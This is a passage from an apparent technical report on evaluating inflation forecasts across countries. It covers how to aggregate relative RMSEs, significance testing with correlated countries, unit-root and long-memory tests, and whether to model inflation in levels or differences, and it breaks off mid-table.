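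Professional forecasters did better than the models. Duncan and Martínez-García compared the benchmark with the average forecasts that the firm Consensus Economics collects, using a shorter sample that covers 12 of the countries from late 2006 onwards. The benchmark's RMSE was about the same as the forecasters' one quarter ahead (a median ratio of 1.00) but 19 percent higher four quarters ahead. Duncan and Martínez-García suggest that forecasters can use judgement to spot structural breaks that models miss.

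Peru is the reason to prefer medians in this study. Its quarterly inflation averaged 7,577 percent at an annual rate from 1980 to 1990 and 3 percent from 2003 to 2016. Models estimated on both periods gave absurd forecasts for the second. At a one-quarter horizon, an autoregression with two lags had an RMSE about a thousand times the benchmark's, so if the benchmark typically missed by 2 percentage points, the autoregression missed by about 2,000.

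Duncan and Martínez-García publish the ratio for every country, so other rules can be tried on that comparison. The figures below were calculated for this report from their ratios. The flipped column has the autoregression in the numerator.

| Rule | Benchmark relative to autoregression | Flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ratios | 0.90 | about 72 |
| Median ratio | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Geometric mean | about 0.57 | about 1.7 |
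| Geometric mean without Peru | 0.94 | 1.07 |
| Geometric mean without Peru and Mexico | 1.01 | 0.99 |

With the benchmark's error in the numerator, Peru's ratio of 0.001 can lower the 14-country average by only about 0.07, because no ratio can fall below zero. Inverting the ratio turns it into 1,000, which dominates the other 13 countries and gives an average of 72. Because 0.001 is rounded, the true average could be anywhere from about 49 to 144.

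The geometric mean gives the same ranking whichever forecast is the denominator, but Peru still strongly affects it. It puts the benchmark's RMSE 43 percent below the autoregression's, although the two forecasts tie in the median country and each is more accurate in seven countries. Without Peru and Mexico, the autoregression is slightly ahead. The geometric mean reduces the influence of extreme ratios above 1 but increases the influence of ratios close to zero.

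*fev-bench* limits this influence by replacing any ratio below 0.01 with 0.01 and any above 100 with 100. Replacing Peru's ratio with 0.01 raises the geometric mean from 0.57 to 0.68. A lower limit of 0.1 would raise it to 0.80, so the evaluator should choose the limit in advance. Once a limit changes a ratio, the ranking may also depend on the benchmark again. Showing the result with and without the extreme country seems more informative, especially when the cause is known, as it is for Peru.

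### What a count of wins leaves out

Counting the countries where each model wins keeps an extreme result in one country, such as Peru, from dominating the ranking, because a win by a factor of 1,000 counts the same as a win by a factor of 1.001. The drawback is that the count ignores the size of each win. *fev-bench* lists another drawback, which is that adding a new model can change the win rates of the existing models when those rates are averaged over all opponents.

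The number of first places depends even more on which models are compared. In the 91-country study, the elastic net had a lower average RMSE than the plain autoregression at every horizon, but it had the lowest RMSE of all the models in only 5 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent for the autoregression. Counting first places gives no credit to a model that always comes a close second. Two similar models can also split the first places between them, as the random forest and the ensemble that contains it probably did.

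With three models, head-to-head wins can form a cycle. Suppose the models' RMSEs in three countries are 1, 2 and 3 for model X, 2, 3 and 1 for model Y, and 3, 1 and 2 for model Z. Then X beats Y in two of the three countries, Y beats Z in two, and Z beats X in two.

A count also does not show which countries the model forecasts worse than its benchmark. *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (2023) compares autoregressions with and without average inflation across countries as an extra predictor. The extra predictor lowered the RMSE in most countries, but not in the United States, Japan, Germany or France. The RMSE rose by 10 percent in the United States and 32 percent in Japan. A count of countries therefore favors the extra predictor, but someone interested in most of the world's large economies would prefer the model without it.

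### Tests of equal accuracy and shared shocks

Any of these leads could be due to chance. The Diebold-Mariano test checks this for one country at a time. At longer horizons the forecast periods overlap, so one shock affects several consecutive errors, and the test's standard error must account for this. The ordinary test is also biased against the larger model when one model contains the other, as an autoregression with global inflation contains the plain autoregression. Estimating the extra coefficients adds noise to the larger model's forecasts even if global inflation is irrelevant. Duncan and Martínez-García use a correction by Todd Clark and Kenneth West in such cases.

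Studies with many countries usually report how often the test finds a significant difference in accuracy. *International vulnerability of inflation* (2024) does this for 115 countries, testing whether international factors improve forecasts of the range of possible inflation outcomes. In one comparison, the share of significant results was 71.8 percent among European countries and 68.6 percent among advanced economies, both higher than in the full sample. Even when two models are equally accurate, a test at the 10 percent level should find a significant difference by chance in one or two countries out of 14.

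The result of a significance test also depends on which errors it compares. In the 91-country study, the plain autoregression beats the random walk significantly in 82 percent of countries, even though its average RMSE at twelve months is 15 percent higher. Medeiros and colleagues use a test that averages squared errors over all four horizons. The random walk's average RMSE is 0.9 percentage points at one month and 0.3 at twelve, so the twelve-month horizon contributes only about a twentieth of the random walk's total squared error, and the test provides very little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

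Significant results in a large share of countries are weaker evidence than they look, because inflation rates move together across countries. Medeiros and colleagues cite Matteo Ciccarelli and Benoît Mojon, who found in 2010 that a single global factor explains most of the variance of inflation in 22 OECD countries. When oil prices jump, a model that misses the rise in German inflation will probably miss it in Austria too, so the two errors are closer to one observation than to two.

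A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the difference in losses has the same variance in all N countries and the same correlation r between any two of them. The average over all countries is then only as precise as an average over this many independent countries:

N / [1 + (N − 1) × r]

If scores from 91 countries have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their average is about as precise as the average of 9.1 independent scores. With a correlation of 0.2, the equivalent number is 4.8, and adding more countries could not raise it above 5. For 14 countries and a correlation of 0.2, it is 3.9.

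Correlation between countries weakens the evidence from the ensemble's 66 wins out of 91 at twelve months. If the countries were independent and the two forecasts equally good, 66 wins would be 4.3 standard deviations above the expected number, which would practically rule out chance. If wins had a correlation of 0.1 between countries, 66 wins would be only 1.4 standard deviations above, which is not significant by the usual standards. With the same correlation, the 86 wins at one month would still be 2.7 standard deviations above.

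The timing of the gains adds to the doubt about the longest horizon. At one to six months, the random forest's advantage over the random walk built up steadily throughout the test period and jumped in the 2008–09 recession. At twelve months, it was flat or shrinking in many countries before the recession, rose steeply after it and then levelled off. So much of the evidence for the random forest at that horizon comes from a single worldwide episode.

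Duncan and Martínez-García allow for shared shocks by testing all 14 countries in one system of equations, in which the differences in squared errors can be correlated across countries. For three of the benchmark's strongest rivals, the test rejects at every horizon the hypothesis that the rival and the benchmark are equally accurate in all 14 countries. A rejection does not identify the better forecast. At one quarter, the benchmark had the lower squared error in only six or seven countries, and Duncan and Martínez-García do not claim that it was more accurate at that horizon. At the longer horizons, it had the lower squared error in 10 to 14 countries.

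### What to report beside the average

The most useful supplement to a combined ranking is a table of relative RMSEs for every country, even if it has to go in an appendix. With it, readers can combine the scores by whatever rule they prefer and check whether a single country, such as Peru, determines the result. The benchmark also needs an exact definition, because studies use the name "random walk" for several different forecasts.

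A geometric mean and a count of wins work well together as a summary, because the mean reflects the size of the differences and a single country cannot dominate the count. *fev-bench* and *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a more recent forecasting benchmark, report both. For inflation, it makes sense to add the median and the worst ratio. The ensemble's 66 wins and its worst ratio of 4.82 together describe its twelve-month forecasts much better than 1.013 or 1.072 does. If the sample includes both stable and volatile countries, separate results for the two groups will show whether the same model is best in both.

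The summary should also come with a margin of error. *fev-bench* calculates one by drawing 1,000 random samples of its tasks, with replacement, and recalculating the scores each time. Doing the same with countries would treat them as independent and make the margin too narrow. A better method for inflation is to draw blocks of consecutive months or quarters and keep all countries together within each block, which preserves the shocks they shared. If a ranking changes whenever the sample leaves out 2008–09, it depends heavily on forecasts from that recession and is weak evidence of accuracy in ordinary years.

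## Testing whether an inflation series is stationary

The standard argument for forecasting the change in inflation instead of its level is that inflation has a unit root. Researchers have tested this for decades without settling it, partly because the tests have low power and partly because the answer differs between countries and periods.

### Before running a test

The first step is to plot the series. *Semiparametric Estimation of Fractional Integration* (2025), a comparison of methods for measuring persistence, also recommends this. A plot shows whether inflation keeps crossing its average or spends decades on one side of it. It can also reveal one-off events that can distort a test's result. When a government raises value-added tax, for example, the month-on-month rate jumps and then drops straight back, so inflation seems to return to its mean faster than it usually does.

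The second step is to choose the inflation rate to test, which should be the one the forecaster will model, because year-on-year rates are much more persistent than monthly ones. Monthly rates without seasonal adjustment also need a correction for seasonality, such as a separate constant for each calendar month.

The third step is to mark the dates of major monetary policy changes, for example when a country adopted an inflation target or introduced a new currency. These dates, like the start date for a MASE scale, should come from the historical record rather than the test results. If those results will influence a forecasting model, the test data should end with the training sample.

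### Two tests with opposite null hypotheses

The augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test takes a unit root as its null hypothesis, the assumption that stands unless the data contradict it. It uses this regression:

Δπₜ = α + φπₜ₋₁ + γ₁Δπₜ₋₁ + … + γₚΔπₜ₋ₚ + uₜ

Here Δπₜ is the first difference of inflation and uₜ is the error term. The lagged differences account for short-run autocorrelation. Without them, the regression is the AR(1) model with φ = ρ − 1. The coefficient φ is negative if inflation returns to a mean, because high inflation then tends to fall, and zero if inflation has a unit root.

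The test statistic is the estimate of φ divided by its standard error. Under a unit root it does not follow the normal distribution, so the 5 percent critical value is about −2.9 instead of the usual −1.65. Some software adds a time trend to the regression. This seldom makes sense for inflation, because the alternative to a unit root would then be an inflation rate that rises or falls along a straight line forever.

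The KPSS test, which takes its name from its four authors' initials, has stationarity as its null hypothesis. It adds up the deviations of inflation from its sample mean, with Sₜ as the running total up to period t:

KPSS = (S₁² + S₂² + … + S_T²) / (T² × ω²)

T is the number of periods, and ω² is the long-run variance, which is the ordinary variance plus an allowance for autocorrelation. In a stationary series, positive and negative deviations soon cancel, so the running totals stay small. The test rejects stationarity at the 5 percent level if the statistic exceeds 0.463.

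Country L's training sample illustrates the calculation, although five observations are far too few for a real test. The rates were 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 percent, and their mean was 0.3. The running totals of the deviations from that mean are −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0, and their squares sum to 0.03. With a variance of 0.02 and no allowance for autocorrelation, the statistic is 0.03 / (25 × 0.02) = 0.06. If the same five rates had come in descending order, from 0.5 down to 0.1, the squares would sum to 0.26 and the statistic would be 0.52.

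| ADF (null: unit root) | KPSS (null: stationary) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Does not reject | Inflation is probably stationary |
| Does not reject | Rejects | A unit root, or a shift in the mean |
| Does not reject | Does not reject | The sample is too short or too noisy to tell |
| Rejects | Rejects | Neither description fits, perhaps because of long memory or a break |

*Navigating Inflation in Ghana* (2024) gives an example using Ghanaian inflation from 2010 to 2021. The ADF statistic for the inflation rate was −1.63, above the 5 percent critical value of −2.88, so the test did not reject a unit root (p = 0.46). For the first difference, the ADF statistic was −9.62, which clearly rejected a unit root. The KPSS statistic for the first difference was 0.1584, well below the 5 percent critical value of 0.463, so both tests indicate that the change in inflation was stationary.

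This does not establish that the inflation rate had a unit root. The first difference of a stationary series is also stationary, so the results for the difference cannot show whether differencing was necessary. The KPSS statistic for the rate itself is missing. If it were 0.8, the pair of tests would point to a unit root or a shift in the mean. With a value of 0.2, the twelve years of data could not distinguish a unit root from slow mean reversion.

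Even tests with the same null hypothesis can give different results. *Causes of Failure of the Phillips Curve* (2025) applies the ADF test and the Phillips-Perron test, which corrects for autocorrelation in a different way, to 144 observations per country. The respective p-values were 0.04 and 0.07 for Mexican inflation, and 0.06 and practically zero for Norwegian inflation. At the 5 percent level, the ADF test therefore rejects a unit root for Mexico but not for Norway, while the Phillips-Perron test rejects it for Norway but not for Mexico.

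### Why the tests often miss stationarity

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false. The ADF test has little power when ρ is close to 1. In simulations with 100 observations, or 25 years of quarterly data, the basic version at the 5 percent level detects stationarity about 87 percent of the time if ρ is 0.8, 33 percent if it is 0.9, 13 percent if it is 0.95 and 6 percent if it is 0.99. The test therefore usually fails to detect stationarity when ρ is 0.95, even though half of any shock disappears within three and a half years.

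Switching from quarterly to monthly data barely raises the power of a unit root test. Power depends mainly on T × (1 − ρ), where T is the number of observations and ρ is the autoregressive coefficient. A quarterly ρ of 0.9 corresponds to a monthly ρ of about 0.965, so over 25 years the product is 10 with quarterly data and 10.4 with monthly data. Only a longer sample period raises power much, and a longer period is more likely to include a change of monetary regime.

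Better tests exist, but their power is limited. Elliott, Rothenberg and Stock (1996) derived the highest power any test could have against each value of ρ. This maximum is 50 percent when T × (1 − ρ) is about 7, so if ρ is 0.95, even the best possible test needs about 35 years of quarterly data to have an even chance of detecting stationarity.

The KPSS test rejects stationarity too often when a stationary series returns to its mean slowly, because the running totals of its deviations from the mean become large. A larger allowance for autocorrelation reduces these false rejections but also makes true unit roots harder to detect.

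### How a shift in the mean imitates a unit root

Suppose an inflation target lowers mean inflation from 6 to 2 percent halfway through the sample. In each half, inflation has a standard deviation of 1 point around its mean, and ρ is 0.5. A regression with a single mean estimates it at 4 percent, so inflation averages about 2 points above the estimated mean in the first half and 2 points below it in the second. This adds 4 to both the variance, which rises from 1 to 5, and the covariance between neighbouring periods, which rises from 0.5 to 4.5. The estimate of ρ is then about 4.5 / 5 = 0.9.

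Andrew Levin and Jeremy Piger pointed out in 2004 that ignoring structural breaks can exaggerate the persistence of inflation, as *A unified theory for ARMA models with varying coefficients* (2021) recounts. For example, *Does Banque de France control inflation and unemployment?* (2013) reports that Laurent Bilke's study of French inflation from 1972 to 2004 decisively rejected a unit root after allowing for one break in the mean, which Bilke placed in the mid-1980s.

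If the date of a break is uncertain, the test can search for it. *Can Renewable Energy Mitigate Inflationary Pressures from Energy Imports?* (2026), a study of Türkiye, uses two such tests. The Zivot-Andrews test tries every admissible date for a single break in the mean, the trend or both, and keeps the date that gives the strongest evidence against a unit root. This search makes low test statistics more likely by chance, so the 5 percent critical value for a break in the mean is −4.80. The null hypothesis is a unit root without a break, so the test can also reject it when the series has both a unit root and a break. The Lee-Strazicich test avoids this problem by allowing one or two breaks under both hypotheses.

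### Year-on-year rates and long memory

The overlap between consecutive year-on-year rates also makes inflation look persistent. Even if monthly rates were independent, the year-on-year rate would have an autocorrelation of 11/12 (0.92) after one month, 0.5 after six months and zero after twelve. Adding up twelve monthly rates makes stationarity harder to detect in a sample of ordinary length, although in theory it neither creates nor removes a unit root. An ADF regression for year-on-year rates therefore needs at least twelve lagged differences.

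Between fast mean reversion and a unit root lies long memory, in which shocks fade, but much more slowly than in an AR(1) model. Hassler and Pohle (2019), in *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity*, call inflation the classical example in macroeconomics. The usual model differences the series by a fraction d instead of a whole number:

(1 − L)ᵈπₜ = πₜ − dπₜ₋₁ + [d(d − 1) / 2]πₜ₋₂ − …

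L stands for a lag of one period. The series has short memory if d is 0 and a unit root if d is 1. It is stationary if d is below 0.5. If d is between 0.5 and 1, the series is not stationary, but shocks still fade eventually. If d is 0.4, 40 percent of a shock remains after one month, 10 percent after a year and about 2.5 percent after ten years. In an AR(1) model with ρ at 0.4, 40 percent also remains after one month, but almost none remains after a year.

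If inflation has long memory, the ADF and KPSS tests may both reject, because the series is neither a random walk nor quick to settle. *Fractional integration and cointegration* (2022) describes a study of monthly postwar data for ten countries that found long memory with eventual mean reversion in all of them except Japan, where short memory remained plausible.

Long memory and breaks in the mean are hard to tell apart. *Semiparametric Estimation of Fractional Integration* examines monthly French inflation from January 1955 to March 2025. Over the whole period, six estimators put the order of integration, d, between 0.12 and 0.80. The paper then splits the data at March 1973 and October 1984. Annualised inflation averages 4.6, 10.3 and 1.9 percent in the three parts. If the breaks had created all the apparent memory, d should fall to about zero within each part. With one of the more robust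 estimators it is 0.48, 0.45 and 0.37, so French inflation seems to have both breaks and long memory.

That conclusion depends on technical choices. For the years before 1973, a narrower setting of the same estimator gives a d of only 0.09. Breaks and long memory can also be mistaken for each other, because breaks inflate estimates of d and long memory causes standard break tests to find too many breaks.

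### What panels of countries added

Culver and Papell (1997), in *Is There a Unit Root in the Inflation Rate?*, tested inflation rates in 13 OECD countries. Testing each country separately, they found evidence of stationarity in only four. When they pooled the countries into panels, they strongly rejected a unit root, even in some panels of only three countries.

Low power can explain the contrast between the single-country and panel results. If inflation were stationary in all 13 countries and each test had a one-in-three chance of detecting it, the tests would detect it in 4.3 countries on average. A panel test gains power by pooling evidence across countries, but Culver and Papell's test assumed that the countries' inflation series were independent and had no structural breaks.

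Basher and Westerlund (2006), in *Is there Really a Unit Root in the Inflation Rate?*, reanalysed the same monthly data, from February 1957 to September 1994. They found an average correlation of 0.55 between the countries' regression errors. By the formula for correlated scores, 13 such countries carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. They then applied newer tests, some of which allow for common shocks or breaks. Every test with a unit root as its null hypothesis rejected it in all 11 panels. The one test with stationarity as its null rejected it in five panels, but Basher and Westerlund dismiss those rejections as marginal.

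For some of these tests, Basher and Westerlund first subtracted each month's cross-country average from every country's inflation rate. This also removes any unit root that all the countries share equally. A rejection then shows that the countries' inflation rates did not drift apart, but a forecaster also needs to know whether each country's inflation is itself stationary.

Allowing for breaks also changed the results for individual countries. In *Is there a unit root in the inflation rate?*, Narayan and Narayan (2010) studied 17 OECD countries. Tests without breaks generally indicated a unit root. A KPSS test with several breaks indicated that inflation was stationary in 10 countries but not in the other seven, so breaks do not explain every apparent unit root.

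### Results that include the recent surge

The largest recent study rejects a unit root for most countries. Nazlioglu, Tarakci and colleagues (2026), in *Inflation shocks*, used consumer prices in 75 countries from January 1980 to December 2022. They handled common shocks by adding the average inflation rate across countries, mₜ, to each country's regression. Without the extra lags, it is equivalent to:

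Δπᵢₜ = αᵢ + φᵢπᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + aᵢmₜ₋₁ + bᵢΔmₜ + eᵢₜ

The test statistic for country i again comes from φᵢ, and the panel statistic is the average of these statistics over all countries. The panel test rejected a unit root, but that only means inflation is stationary in some of the countries. The individual tests rejected a unit root in 60 of the 75 countries.

Nazlioglu and colleagues also estimated persistence separately for months in which inflation was low, typical or high given its recent past. They rejected a unit root in 73 countries at the 10th percentile, in 67 at the median and in only 9 at the 90th percentile. Upward shocks therefore seem to last much longer than downward ones. A country's inflation can still be stationary overall, but a single value of ρ describes it poorly during a surge.

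Usman and Gil-Alana (2025), in *Inflation Persistence in the G7*, reached a very different conclusion. They estimated d twice from monthly data starting in 1971, with samples ending in December 2019 and in March 2023. The table gives their estimates, whose 95 percent confidence intervals extend 0.08 to 0.17 on either side. For three of the countries, it also gives the range of estimates from *Semiparametric Estimation of Fractional Integration* for monthly inflation rates from 1957 to 1997.

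| Country | Monthly rates, 1957–1997 | 1971–2019 | 1971–March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | – | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| France | 0.45–0.82 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| Germany | – | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| Italy | – | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Japan | – | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| United Kingdom | 0.34–0.49 | 1.31 | 1.34 |
| United States | 0.56–0.66 | 1.06 | 1.07 |

Usman and Gil-Alana could not reject a unit root for Germany, Japan or the United States in either sample, or for Canada in the longer one. For France, Italy and the United Kingdom, the order of integration, d, was significantly above 1, so even the change in inflation would have long memory.

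The gap between the columns is much larger than the effect of the surge. The periods and estimation methods differ, but the type of inflation rate is probably an important reason for the gap. The modest volatility of Usman and Gil-Alana's series suggests that they used year-on-year rates. Consecutive year-on-year rates overlap, which should not affect the true d but adds short-run autocorrelation that an estimator can mistake for long memory. In simulations with 500 observations, *Semiparametric Estimation of Fractional Integration* found that strong short-run autocorrelation (a coefficient of 0.8) raised most estimates of d by 0.4 or more. Usman and Gil-Alana's method allows for short-run autocorrelation, but their model has no breaks, even though their data include the disinflation of the 1980s.

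Economists at the Federal Reserve found that persistence rose after the pandemic but stayed well short of a unit root. De Michelis, Lofstrom and colleagues (2024), in *Has the Inflation Process Become More Persistent?*, regressed quarterly core inflation, which leaves out volatile items such as energy, on its two previous values. They controlled for energy prices, supply disruptions and the strength of the economy. The sum of the two coefficients on past inflation plays the role of ρ. These are the country estimates from the data that the Federal Reserve published with the study:

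| Economy | 2000–2019 | 2004–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Euro area | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Japan | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| United Kingdom | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| United States | −0.11 | 0.59 |

Across the five economies combined, persistence was 0.33 before 2021 and 0.31 higher afterwards, though the rise was not always statistically significant in individual countries. De Michelis and colleagues note that the increase would have been larger without the controls for energy prices and supply disruptions. These controls matter for a forecaster because a model that uses only past inflation has to treat a lasting energy shock as persistence in inflation itself.

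These studies end before or shortly after inflation began to fall. De Soyres, Pradhan and Saijid (2026) report in *Is the Inflation Process in Advanced Economies Different After the Pandemic?* that by January 2026 inflation was close to 2 percent in Canada and the euro area but still somewhat above target in the United States and the United Kingdom. They found that core inflation remained higher than its pre-2020 relationship with the share of falling prices would predict. They think the inflation process may have changed but want more data before calling the change lasting.

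### One rule for a whole panel

The evidence does not support differencing inflation in every country, or in none, by default, because either choice assumes that all countries have the same kind of series. In the 75-country study, the tests failed to reject a unit root in 15 countries, though some of those failures may reflect low power. A country's result can also depend on which other countries are tested with it. Nazlioglu and colleagues rejected a unit root for Denmark when they tested all 75 countries together, but not when they included only high-income ones.

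A common rule can still be reasonable when every country in the sample had an inflation target throughout the period, because the target is an economic reason to expect each country's inflation to return to a mean, even where 20 years of data cannot confirm it. This argument fails for a panel that combines Switzerland with Peru and starts in 1980. For such a panel, the evaluator should at least show the test results by country, with and without breaks, and report separate forecast rankings for the countries where the evidence contradicts the common rule.

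## Forecasting inflation in levels or in first differences

A forecaster who cannot tell whether inflation has a unit root still has to choose a model. A model in levels pulls the forecast back towards a mean, while a model in first differences starts from the latest inflation rate without that pull. All scores below are for forecasts of the inflation rate itself, whether the model is in levels or first differences.

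### What the mean is worth when it is known

Suppose inflation follows the AR(1) model and the forecaster knows μ and ρ exactly. The forecast for h periods ahead is then μ + ρʰ(πₜ − μ), and its error comes only from shocks after period t. Its mean squared error is V × (1 − ρ²ʰ), where V is the variance of inflation around its mean.

The random walk forecast misses the same shocks. It also misses the part of today's deviation that fades over the h periods, which is (1 − ρʰ)(πₜ − μ). On average this adds V × (1 − ρʰ)² to the mean squared error:

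random walk: V × (1 − ρ²ʰ) + V × (1 − ρʰ)² = 2V × (1 − ρʰ)

random walk divided by AR(1): 2 × (1 − ρʰ) / (1 − ρ²ʰ) = 2 / (1 + ρʰ)

| ρ | 1 period ahead | 4 periods ahead | 12 periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.21 | 1.56 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |

With ρ at 0.9, the random walk's RMSE is therefore only 2.6 percent higher than the AR(1)'s at one period, but 25 percent higher at twelve. Wrongly differencing a stationary series raises forecast errors mainly at long horizons. For positive ρ, the ratio of mean squared errors never exceeds 2, so the random walk's RMSE is at most 41 percent higher.

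These figures average over times when inflation is close to its mean and times when it is far from it. When inflation is at its mean, the two forecasts are identical. When the mean is 2 percent, inflation is 6 percent and ρ is 0.9, the forecasts for twelve periods ahead differ by 2.9 percentage points. A test period in which inflation always stayed close to its mean therefore provides almost no evidence about which approach is better.

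The random walk represents other differenced models reasonably well here. If the forecaster fits an AR(1) to the changes of a stationary AR(1) series, the coefficient is about −(1 − ρ)/2, or −0.05 when ρ is 0.9. The forecast reverses a twentieth of the last change and then settles close to the latest rate.

### Estimating the mean and the persistence

Forecasters have to estimate μ and ρ, and the sample mean of a persistent series is imprecise. With 100 quarters of data, a standard deviation of 2 points and ρ at 0.9, the standard error of the mean is 0.83 points, about four times what it would be for 100 independent observations. If ρ is known and only μ is estimated, the random walk's twelve-period ratio falls from 1.56 to 1.42, so the levels model keeps most of its advantage.

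Estimates of ρ are also too low on average, by roughly (1 + 3ρ)/T with T observations. If the true value is 0.95 and T is 100, the average estimate is about 0.91. A forecaster using that estimate would expect about a third of today's deviation to remain after twelve periods, while the true value implies 54 percent.

Estimating the two parameters raises the mean squared error of a one-period-ahead forecast by about 2/T, or 2 percent with 100 observations. Using the random walk instead raises it by 5.3 percent when ρ is 0.9 and by 0.5 percent when ρ is 0.99. The two losses are equal at about 38 observations when ρ is 0.9 and about 400 when ρ is 0.99. The true break-even points are probably higher, because the 2/T approximation slightly understates the estimation loss near a unit root. Differencing can therefore be the better choice for one-quarter forecasts of a very persistent inflation series,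 even if the series is stationary.

### When the mean has moved

A model in levels has a worse problem if mean inflation has changed since the period covered by the data. Suppose the forecaster has the right ρ but a mean that is wrong by δ points. The levels forecast then misses by an extra (1 − ρʰ) × δ, which adds (1 − ρʰ)² × δ² to its mean squared error. The random walk's mean squared error exceeds that of a levels forecast with the correct mean by (1 − ρʰ)² × V, where V is the variance of inflation around its true mean. The random walk is therefore more accurate if δ² is greater than V, which means the forecaster's mean is wrong by more than one standard deviation of inflation. This holds at every horizon and for every positive ρ below 1.

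This condition is easy to meet in countries that have brought inflation down. V is small when a central bank keeps inflation within about a percentage point of its target, and an average that includes the years before the target can easily be off by more than that.

Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, makes the general case for differencing as protection against shifts in the mean. He works with systems of several variables in which some terms pull the variables back towards a long-run relationship. If the mean of that relationship shifts, a model with these terms keeps pulling its forecasts towards the old mean. A model in differences omits these terms, so it is misspecified for the past, but its forecasts are not tied to the old mean. Hendry says that neither differencing nor the related technique of correcting the intercept has any rationale when the model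 is correctly specified.

A single series without shocks illustrates the mechanism. Inflation has been at 6 percent, the mean drops to 2 percent, and ρ is 0.5. Each quarter the forecaster predicts the next quarter's inflation, still using a mean of 6 percent in the levels model.

| Quarter after the shift | Actual | Levels forecast | Error | Random walk forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
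| 1 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 | −2 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 4.25 | −2 | 2.5 | −0.25 |

Both forecasts miss the shift. The levels model then makes the same error every quarter, while the random walk's error halves. Differencing therefore helps after a break only if the forecaster must keep using a model that does not yet reflect it.

An intercept correction adds the last forecast error to the next forecast. In the example, it changes the second quarter's forecast from 5 to 3, which is correct. With real data, the last error also contains a shock that will not recur, and the correction carries that shock into the next forecast. Duncan and Martínez-García found both effects when they corrected all nine forecasts competing with their four-quarter average. One quarter ahead, the correction made the competing forecasts less accurate, and the average's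 typical RMSE advantage grew from 5 to 15 percent. Twelve quarters ahead, the advantage shrank from 25 to 15 percent because bias mattered more than the shocks at that horizon.

In practice the forecaster re-estimates the model, and the estimated mean falls between the old and new means. In the earlier example, an inflation target lowers the mean from 6 to 2 percent halfway through the sample, with a standard deviation of 1 point and ρ at 0.5. An AR(1) fitted to the whole sample has a mean of 4 percent and a ρ of about 0.9. The table shows the theoretical RMSE, in percentage points, once inflation has settled around 2 percent.

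| Forecast | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) in levels, whole sample | 0.97 | 1.35 | 1.77 |
| Random walk | 1.00 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| Average of the last four quarters | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| AR(1) in levels, new mean and true ρ | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The whole-sample model does surprisingly well at short horizons because its estimate of ρ is far too high, which keeps its forecasts near the latest rate, much as differencing would. Over twelve quarters its forecasts move toward the false mean, and it does worst of the four models. The model in the bottom row does best at every horizon, so a forecaster who can date the shift with confidence should use levels and drop the data from before the shift.

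### Averages, drifting trends and long-run expectations

Several popular models avoid the choice between a fixed mean and the latest rate. The simplest, Atkeson and Ohanian's, forecasts inflation as its average over the last four quarters. In 2001 they showed that since 1984 this model had predicted American inflation over the next year better than Phillips curve models, which forecast inflation from unemployment or another measure of economic slack.

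Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, split inflation into a trend that follows a random walk and a temporary disturbance:

πₜ = τₜ + ηₜ

τₜ = τₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The forecast for every horizon is the current estimate of the trend, τₜ. If the variances of the two shocks are constant, this estimate is a weighted average of past inflation, with weights that shrink by a factor of θ for each quarter further back: 1 − θ on the latest quarter, (1 − θ)θ on the one before, and so on. The larger the movements in the trend are relative to the noise, the smaller θ is and the more weight the latest quarter gets. Stock and Watson's full model lets both variances change over time, so the weights change too.

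They fitted the constant-variance version to the American GDP price index, a broader measure than consumer prices. The standard deviation of the trend shocks fell from 0.91 points in 1960–1983 to 0.26 in 1984–2004, while that of the temporary shocks fell only from 0.66 to 0.61. θ rose from 0.28 to 0.66. A θ of 0.66 gives the last four quarters about four fifths of the weight, which is close to what Atkeson and Ohanian's average gives them. That average forecast well after 1984 because its weights were close to the right ones for that period, and it should have forecast badly in the 1970s.

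Another option is to keep the pull towards a mean but take the mean from outside the sample. The forecaster replaces μ in the AR(1) formula with a long-run expectation, usually from a survey, and assumes that inflation's deviation from it will fade. With inflation at 6 percent and ρ at 0.9, a rise in the survey figure from 2 to 3 percent lifts the forecast for twelve periods ahead from 3.1 to 3.8 percent without re-estimation. Faust and Wright (2013), in *Forecasting Inflation*, compared a large set of methods and found that survey forecasts were more accurate than the models, often by a wide margin. A simple glide path from the survey's figure for the current quarter to its long-run figure was about as accurate as the surveys.

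This approach works poorly in countries where long-run expectations are missing or unstable. For example, the Turkish central bank revised its end-2027 forecast by six points, which shows how far such an anchor can move at once.

The models differ most visibly in how much their forecasts change after a surprise. The table shows how many percentage points each model adds to its forecasts when inflation has been steady and then comes in one point higher in the latest quarter.

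| Model | Next quarter | 12 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AR(1) in levels, ρ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| AR(1) in differences, coefficient −0.4 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Drifting trend, θ = 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Drifting trend, θ = 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Average of the last four quarters | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Deviation from a long-run expectation, ρ = 0.9, survey unchanged | 0.90 | 0.28 |

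### How these models have scored

Stock and Watson's benchmark was an autoregression in the change in inflation, so it imposed a unit root on inflation. They re-estimated it each quarter on all data since 1960. The table shows their ratios of mean squared errors as relative RMSEs. The last row gives the benchmark's RMSE in percentage points.

| Forecast | 1970–83: 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 1984–2004: 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
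|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
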